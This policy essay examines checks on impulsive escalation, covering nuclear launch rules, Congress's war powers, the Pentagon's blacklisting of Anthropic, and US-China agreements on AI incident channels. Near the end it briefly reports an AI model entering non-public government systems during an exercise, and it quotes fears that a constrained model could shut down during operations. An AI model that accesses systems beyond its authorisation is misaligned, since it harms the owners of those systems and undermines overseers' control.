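According to War on the Rocks, almost all nuclear-armed countries claim to have some form of two-person rule, and many give a defence minister or military chief an important role. The details of these rules are often unclear, but they show that a country can require a second person's agreement and still keep a nuclear deterrent. The best-known example of a second person making a difference is from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. By one crew member's account, the captain of a Soviet submarine harassed by American ships wanted to ready a nuclear torpedo, but Vasili Arkhipov, another senior officer on board, talked him out of it. Other accounts dispute how close the captain came. The case for requiring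 more people to approve a launch therefore rests mainly on argument, but the argument is good when the United States is not under attack and has time to think.

### What human control of AI covers

In December 2024 Congress made it US policy that AI should not weaken the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This guards against a machine launching by itself, but not against a president who orders a strike after reading an AI system's mistaken summary, because a person would still make that decision and other people would carry it out. A bill that Markey, Lieu and others introduced in 2023 would have gone further by denying money to any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but it had not passed when that Congress ended. Any bill still pending now will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

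For other weapons, the main rule is a Pentagon directive, last revised in January 2023. It requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must review most weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, once before development and again before the armed forces receive them. These reviews are a useful protection against impulse because the reviewers did not give the order. But the deputy defence secretary can waive them for urgent military need, which a hasty leader is likely to claim. The directive also does not require the same reviews for software that summarises intelligence or suggests targets to a human operator.

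Congress has required the Pentagon to report changes to the directive within 30 days, and to report periodically on the autonomous weapons it approves. Because these reports come after the decision, they may deter an official who expects awkward questions later, but they can't stop one who acts on impulse.

Economic escalation faces even fewer obstacles. A 1977 law on emergency economic powers lets a president declare an emergency over a foreign threat and block transactions the same day. Congress can pass a resolution to end the emergency, but the president can veto it, so in practice Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Biden used this law in 2023 to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, and he used the Defense Production Act to make AI companies report their safety tests. A president can therefore use these powers either to escalate or to encourage caution.

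### Congress and the use of force

The best statistical evidence for any domestic check concerns Congress. In *Presidents, Congress, and the Use of Force*, Howell and Pevehouse examined how often presidents used force in each quarter between 1945 and 2000. The party make-up of Congress was clearly connected to the frequency of major uses of force, but not minor ones. Their *While Dangers Gather* reports that presidents are less likely to use force when their opponents control Congress, especially when the operation is large and the place is less strategically important.

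Presidents might use force less often under a hostile Congress even if Congress restrains nobody. A foreign government might expect a president with little power over domestic law to look for success abroad, and so avoid giving that president a reason to fight. A Lawfare analysis of the sentiment of more than 100,000 speeches in Congress over 80 years gives more direct evidence of restraint. It found that informal opposition seems to limit even small operations. This conflicts with Howell and Pevehouse's result for minor uses of force, perhaps because party numbers are a crude measure of what members think about a particular operation.

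The War Powers Resolution of 1973 has a worse record. Congress passed it over Nixon's veto to make presidents consult it before sending forces into hostilities and report to it when they do. A president who reports hostilities must end them within 60 days, or 90 at most, unless Congress approves. But presidents avoid making the kind of report that starts this deadline. Of the 121 reports they sent Congress between 1975 and 2006, only one cited the clause that triggers it. The Congressional Research Service's *The War Powers Resolution* (2017) notes several cases in which the president, Congress and the courts were all unwilling to begin the procedure or enforce it.

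The war on Iran showed that the 60-day deadline can have little effect. On 30 April 2026, as the 60 days ran out, the Senate rejected a measure to end the war by 50 votes to 47 (Bloomberg Government's *Senate Rejects War Powers Bid as Iran Conflict Hits 60 Days* (2026)). Trump then declared the hostilities "terminated" because of a ceasefire, although occasional clashes continued and American ships were still patrolling, according to PolitiFact. On 23 June, Republican absences allowed the Senate to vote 50 to 48 to pass a House resolution directing him to withdraw (Jewish Insider's *Senate approves House-passed Iran war powers resolution in largely symbolic move* (2026)).

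That resolution did not go to the president for signature, and a 1983 Supreme Court ruling suggests that Congress cannot bind a president this way. Anderson (2026) argues in *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran* that such votes can still have legal effects, and Al-Monitor (2026) expected this one to put pressure on Trump not to resume hostilities. A month later, the Democrat Gregory Meeks was proposing to sue the administration for ignoring Congress (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

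These events fit Howell and Pevehouse's findings, since the president's party controlled both chambers when the war began. By the same findings, the Democrats' majorities in the new Congress should make another large war less likely. The findings give less reason to expect Congress to restrain a president in a confrontation with China, which any president would consider strategically important. They give no reason to expect it to prevent a small covert operation.

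Congress can also refuse to fund a program. That could have stopped Sentinel, but it is a much weaker check on software that companies have already built.

### Assessments the leader does not control

Independent assessment is the most useful check on threat inflation because it can expose a false reason for escalating, as satellite photographs did with the missile gap. But leaders can ignore expert advice, as Truman did over the hydrogen bomb and Johnson did over Sentinel. Good information seems to slow a decision only when somebody outside the leader's office can see and use it.

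In 2025 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested several DeepSeek models and found them behind leading American ones. Such tests can correct wrong guesses about a rival's progress, at least for models the rival has released. But the department also administers chip export controls, so the center's superiors have policies to defend. They would find it harder to silence an assessor who also reported to Congress.

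Because a president needs officials to carry out an order, they can also slow it, as the laboratories and energy officials apparently did with Trump's nuclear testing order. The evidence for this check comes from individual cases, and the cases people remember are probably those where it worked.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute over Claude, Anthropic's AI model, tested several of these checks at once. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms allowed them to use it for offensive cyber operations, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. That month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every AI contract. Anthropic refused to drop its two remaining limits. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did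 not account for the surveillance AI would make possible.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without limits. Together, the threats implied that the company was both essential and a danger to national security. Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company.

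The written justification came afterwards. Pentagon regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence before such a designation. Instead, Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating with Anthropic, wrote a four-page memo the next business day. Hegseth signed the formal determination a day later. The law also required Hegseth to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his six identical letters to congressional committees discussed none. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes these events.

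In her 27 August order, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. Michael's memo had warned that the company might disable Claude during an operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it could not reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government stopped relying on the memo's warning. The government also conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's order to contractors. On 4 March, the day after the formal determination, Michael had emailed Anthropic that a contract was "very close".

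A month after Lin's ruling, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that this law covers any risk that a person may manipulate a product to deny its use, whatever the motive, and that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. It found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

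The Pentagon's concern about relying on Anthropic was more reasonable than its written case for calling the company a security risk. Michael reported that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Anthropic said this was a misunderstanding and told the Pentagon it had no objection, but a commander might still worry about depending on a supplier that has reservations. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that the maker of an essential system should not reserve control over lawful military uses. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026) quotes the majority's fear that overly constrained models could shut down and make operations fail. A company's contract is also a poor substitute for law, since voters did not choose the company and a competitor can offer looser terms. But the Pentagon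 could have bought from another supplier without calling Anthropic a security risk, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse (2026) wrote on 20 November, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, that the court would probably agree. Meanwhile, the designation the appeals court upheld remains in force.

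The courts did well at holding the government accountable. They made it disclose its reasons, and one of the main ones did not hold up. They were less useful for slowing the decision. The first full ruling came six months after the announcement, although Lin had blocked the government's actions in the meantime with a preliminary order. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation before it, because it was unwilling to manage how the Pentagon obtained AI "during an active military conflict". The judges were also deciding how the government may treat a supplier. Nobody had asked them whether the armed forces were ready to use AI without those limits, and it is hard to see who could bring that question to court before something went wrong.

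The decision to punish Anthropic was hardly sudden, since it followed months of negotiation and then an ultimatum. The breadth of the announcement looks more impulsive, because a day with the department's lawyers would probably have removed the order to contractors that the government later declined to defend. The regulations required a second opinion, but Hegseth could still announce the result before anyone had given one.

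### When checks do harm

Delay can be dangerous when a threat is real. If an AI-assisted cyberattack were spreading through the power grid, a president who needed three signatures before disconnecting the affected systems might act too late. A rule could exempt defensive measures, as the nuclear proposals exempt retaliation, but officials would then have a reason to describe an attack on a rival's data centre as defence.

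The people who control a check can also want more escalation than the leader does. Congress, for example, pressed Eisenhower to arm faster. If members of Congress demanded regular reports on the AI race, they could use those reports to accuse a cautious president of losing the race. Congress slows escalation only when it is more cautious than the president. Senators who want to be president have their own reasons to sound tough.

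Finally, a president can avoid a check by choosing a method it does not cover. If Congress mostly restrains large uses of force, covert sabotage becomes more attractive. Presidents must approve the CIA's covert actions in writing and report them to Congress, though in exceptional cases they may tell only eight of its leaders. The Pentagon has up to 48 hours after a sensitive military cyber operation to notify the committees that oversee it, so China might know about an attack on one of its data centres before Congress did.

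## Can agreements between rivals withstand domestic politics?

An agreement with a rival can restrain a leader whom nobody at home can, but it needs domestic support to survive. The political scientist Robert Putnam described this problem as a two-level game in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988). Leaders bargain with each other, and each also bargains with the legislators, officials, companies and voters at home who could wreck the deal. Putnam called the set of deals that a home audience would accept its "win-set". A deal can last only if the two sides' win-sets overlap.

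Suppose the United States and China want to warn each other about serious AI accidents and must agree on a deadline for the warning. Congress will accept any deadline up to 72 hours, because a slower warning would look worthless. Chinese security officials want at least 24 hours to investigate before they tell a foreign government anything. Any deadline between 24 and 72 hours would satisfy both.

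Suppose the United States and China discuss inspecting each other's data centres. Congress insists on at least four inspections a year, because fewer would look like taking Beijing's word. Chinese officials will accept at most one, because they expect the inspectors to be spies. No number satisfies both Congress and the Chinese officials, even if the two presidents would privately accept two.

A narrow win-set can help a negotiator. If Congress refuses any deadline over 36 hours, the president can truthfully tell Xi so, and the deal will fall between 24 and 36 hours instead of closer to 72. But if a scandal makes Congress insist on 12 hours, no deal is possible, even though neither president has changed their mind. A president who had already signed might have to break the agreement. Putnam called this involuntary defection, as distinct from deliberate cheating, but the rival may not be able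 to tell which has happened.

Leaders can need approval at home even when there is no vote. Xi faces no independent legislature, but he needs ministries and officers to carry out what he promises. Leaders can widen a win-set, the range of deals that would win domestic approval, by compensating opponents or by wording the deal vaguely enough that each government can describe it differently at home.

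### Why hawks find it easier to make peace

A leader's reputation affects what the home audience will accept. Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks tested the saying that only Nixon could go to China in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace* (2019). In their survey experiments, Americans read about a hypothetical president with a hawkish or dovish record who either made a conciliatory move towards an adversary or kept the existing policy. Hawks were better placed to make peace. Respondents had more confidence in conciliation when a hawk pursued it, and tended to see such a hawk as a moderate. Hawks kept this advantage whether or not the conciliation worked.

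Survey respondents judge a president in isolation, but real voters also hear from other politicians. Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Kenneth Schultz argued in *The Ratification Premium* (2018) that doves can still get arms control approved but must concede more to win hawks' support. A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, and the Senate's record on major nuclear agreements broadly fits their argument.

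| Agreement | President who sought approval | Senate vote |
|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Kennedy (Democrat) | 80–19 |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Nixon (Republican) | 88–2 |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter (Democrat) | No vote |
| INF Treaty, 1988 | Reagan (Republican) | 93–5 |
| START I, 1992 | George H. W. Bush (Republican) | 93–6 |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, 1999 | Clinton (Democrat) | 48–51 |
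| Moscow Treaty, 2003 | George W. Bush (Republican) | 95–0 |
| New START, 2010 | Obama (Democrat) | 71–26 |

Winning domestic support for an arms limit can require more spending on arms. New START passed with six votes to spare, and 13 Republicans supported it. Obama's administration had promised about $85 billion over ten years for the laboratories and factories that maintain American nuclear weapons, partly to win Republican votes. Kennedy similarly promised the Joint Chiefs an active programme of underground tests.

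These cases are few, and the treaties required different concessions. The Moscow Treaty had no verification rules of its own, while the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty would have banned nuclear explosions permanently. Carter withdrew SALT II from Senate consideration after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the invasion would also have hurt a treaty negotiated by a hawk. Clinton did win Senate approval for START II by 87 to 4, although George H. W. Bush had signed it.

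Trump probably has a hawk's advantage in selling an AI deal at home. Two weeks before the September 2026 summit, his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Such language makes it harder for Republicans to call a later deal soft. A Democratic president might have to offer new military AI spending to get the same deal accepted. But Beijing also has to believe that the president will keep the bargain, and a hawkish reputation may not reassure it.

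### When a new leader takes over

In *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (2009), Brett Ashley Leeds, Michaela Mattes and Jeremy Vogel studied when states broke military alliances. Non-democracies were more likely to break an alliance after a new leader took power with the support of different groups in society, but such changes had little effect in democracies. This may be because democratic leaders usually need broad support before they make a commitment, so their successors' supporters have less reason to oppose it.

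Alliances are agreements between friends, so the finding may not apply to deals between rivals. Obama agreed to limits on Iran's nuclear programme in 2015 without submitting them to the Senate as a treaty. His successor, Trump, did not want the deal and abandoned it in May 2018, even though international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits.

The ABM Treaty lasted much longer. The five presidents after Nixon kept it, and George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002. The Senate's approval may have helped, but so did the lack of a missile defence worth building. Washington and Beijing have no treaty on AI, so the president who takes office in January 2029 would not need to ask Congress before dropping everything Trump has agreed. A modest agreement may survive mainly because nobody gains much by ending it.

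### What hotlines and naval rules achieved

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, which opened that August. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people have compared the planned AI channel to a Cold War "red telephone". The original hotline was a teleprinter link. Written messages reduced translation errors and gave leaders time to think before replying, a small safeguard against impulse.

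Washington and Moscow first made major use of the hotline during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when they exchanged about 20 messages. After Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship *Liberty*, an American carrier sent aircraft towards it. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the aircraft were going to help the ship. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was entering the war.

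Two days later Kosygin used the same link to threaten military action if Israel did not stop fighting, and Johnson moved his fleet closer to Syria. Leaders could also use the hotline to mislead each other. When Carter used it in 1979 to protest the invasion of Afghanistan, Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had asked for Soviet help. The hotline helped when both sides wanted to avoid a misunderstanding, but it could not resolve a real conflict.

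The Incidents at Sea agreement dealt with a narrower danger. American and Soviet ships often followed each other closely, and in May 1967 the destroyer USS *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days. The two navies' leaders signed the agreement in Moscow in May 1972. It required crews to keep clear of ships they were watching, use agreed signals and avoid simulating attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers. By a common estimate, incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40.

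Other improvements in relations may explain part of that fall, and the agreement did not end dangerous behaviour. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. But officers from both navies met regularly to review incidents, and those meetings continued through the early 1980s, when relations were bitter. The agreement had few domestic opponents. It limited neither navy's fleet, needed no Senate vote, and protected the sailors of both countries. A captain could also see immediately when the other side broke the rules.

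Military communication between the United States and China has a worse record. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance aircraft in April 2001, Chinese officials went hours without answering the US ambassador's calls. The two defence ministries agreed in 2008 to set up a direct telephone link. But China cancelled several military talks after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in August 2022, and its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

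Chinese officers may have been waiting for political instructions, or Beijing may have stayed silent as a punishment. Some Chinese analysts also think crisis rules would encourage American patrols near China by making them safer. A better phone line would not fix any of these problems, so the two governments would have to agree before a crisis that officials may answer calls even when their leaders are angry.

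### What the two governments have agreed on AI

Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to begin official talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, the two presidents affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported this in their accounts of the meeting, but they signed no treaty and announced no way to check compliance.

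The Lima promise required little sacrifice, since neither government had said it wanted machines to launch nuclear weapons. Biden had two months left in office and his party had just lost the election, so he also had little to fear from critics at home. The promise is still useful as a shared standard, but like the policy Congress adopted a month later, it does not cover advice from AI.

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and the two governments began to speak of a constructive relationship of "strategic stability". Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared their accounts and found that the governments meant different things by stability. Washington emphasised deals, while Beijing emphasised a doctrine for the whole relationship. This vagueness can help both leaders at home, but it postpones the argument over what they have promised.

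The two sides strengthened their AI talks during Xi's visit to Washington in September. The American text, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another exchange by November, and a communication channel for "SI incidents", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

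The Chinese list of outcomes, reported in *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (Wang, 2026), contains the same two commitments but uses the term "AI". That does not fit the White House's claim that both leaders had adopted the term "super intelligence", but the difference matters little while Washington uses that term for all AI. It could matter later if an American administration used the term only for the most advanced systems and decided that the commitments did not cover an accident with an ordinary model.

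The governments also emphasised different purposes. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the two countries should use their respective strengths in AI "rather than guard against each other" (Xinhua, *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship*, 2026). Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). Wang could present the agreement as a step towards cooperation, while Kratsios could assure Americans that it gave foreigners no control.

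Neither text defines "incident". Stan reports that before the summit, American officials proposed alerts for AI incidents that threatened national security. That might have served as a threshold, but the White House left it out of its fact sheet. On 10 November Bessent also said he expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that China's public summary did not mention testing.

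Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip controls. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" but does not list any. It also says they agreed to maintain the trade truce, but a Reuters report two days later treated the truce as unsettled. The claim about guardrails therefore needs better evidence.

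The more important claim comes from Bessent. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he told CNBC the day after the meeting that the two presidents had agreed humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview, he said the limit applied to "major" military actions.

A ship's defences that fire automatically at an incoming missile would break a rule covering every military decision, but probably not one covering only major operations. A small cyberattack on a rival's data centre might also fall outside the narrower rule. Bessent did not say whether the human must approve each attack or only switch on the system.

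Beijing's published account supports Bessent only in general terms. Xinhua's report of the Shenzhen meeting includes Xi's wish for AI to remain under human control and a plan to turn "strategic stability" into concrete actions, but it does not mention military decisions or minimum guardrails. Chinese officials may have agreed in private to what Bessent described, or he may have turned a general remark by Xi into a specific commitment. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that as late as 28 November, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

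Much less is known to be in operation. The two countries' trade teams discussed AI shortly before the September summit, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), but there is no public sign that the incident channel has opened. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes found no public information about who would staff the channel or what either government should do after an alert. In September the two militaries also promised to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. That could be more useful than the AI channel in a confrontation over Taiwan, if officers have permission to use it.

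### The dependence on Trump and Xi

Officials on both sides attribute this progress to the two presidents. In his November speech, Bessent said their relationship now defined relations between the countries, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). Wang Yi called their interaction the "most valuable strategic asset" in the relationship. In Shenzhen, Trump spoke of his "very special relationship" with Xi, and the two men held hands and briefly hugged, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

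A personal relationship between leaders can produce agreements quickly. News of the planned AI dialogue first appeared on 21 July 2026, according to Asia Times (2026), and Trump and Xi announced it about two months later. Leaders who meet often can overrule officials who would rather wait, and neither president needed a legislature's approval. Their meeting in Shenzhen went ahead despite the new chip controls, so the relationship can survive some provocation.

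Relations between rivals can change quickly. On 10 October 2025, Trump responded to new Chinese limits on rare earth exports by threatening an extra 100% tariff and writing that he saw no reason to meet Xi. Twenty days later they met in South Korea and agreed to a truce. The quick recovery is encouraging, but a safety channel that closed for twenty days would be of little use in an AI emergency.

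The same few officials also handle several disputes. Bessent is responsible for both tariffs and the AI dialogue, so a quarrel over soybeans could interrupt work on AI accidents. The Incidents at Sea agreement mostly avoided this problem because naval officers ran it. The AI channel would be safer if permanent technical staff ran it, with standing permission to send and answer alerts. Trump and Xi could give that permission at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they expect to meet again.

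### Are modest channels worth having?

The strongest argument for an incident channel is that an accident can look like an attack. EconoTimes reports that an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. If a model did the same to a Chinese military network, officials in Beijing might mistake it for an American cyberattack. The American government would have a strong interest in explaining the accident quickly, and China in listening. Neither would need to trust the other's promises about future behaviour to use the channel.

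A warning would be more believable with evidence that Chinese engineers could check, such as the time the model entered and the addresses it used. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, though he warned that distrust could hinder even those. Domestic audiences in both countries are more likely to accept such exchanges than inspections, because the exchanges would not require American companies to show their models to Chinese officials or the Chinese armed forces to admit American inspectors.

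But a channel would do little about deliberate escalation. A leader who had ordered covert sabotage could use the channel to call the attack an accident, and the victim might then distrust honest warnings too. A channel also would not stop either country from dropping safety tests or rushing AI into its armed forces. It could even help a leader resist stronger measures, since a president who has announced talks with China can tell worried voters that the government is dealing with the danger.

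A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions is especially hard to verify. An outside observer cannot easily tell whether a person considered a target for ten minutes or approved a machine's choice in two seconds. A government could also change the software the day after an inspection. Verification would require access to training records, logs and command procedures, which armed forces guard closely. Without verification, each government may suspect the other of cheating and have reason to loosen its own controls.

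These objections are stronger against treating a channel as arms control than against having one. An alert system could prevent a war that neither side wants even if it did nothing to slow the AI race. Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries still lack shared criteria for sending a warning and a common understanding of how to respond. Those criteria are worth settling before anyone negotiates inspections. Officials could then practise with invented accidents, even when relations are bad. Operators tested the Moscow hotline every hour, including in years when their leaders were on bad terms.
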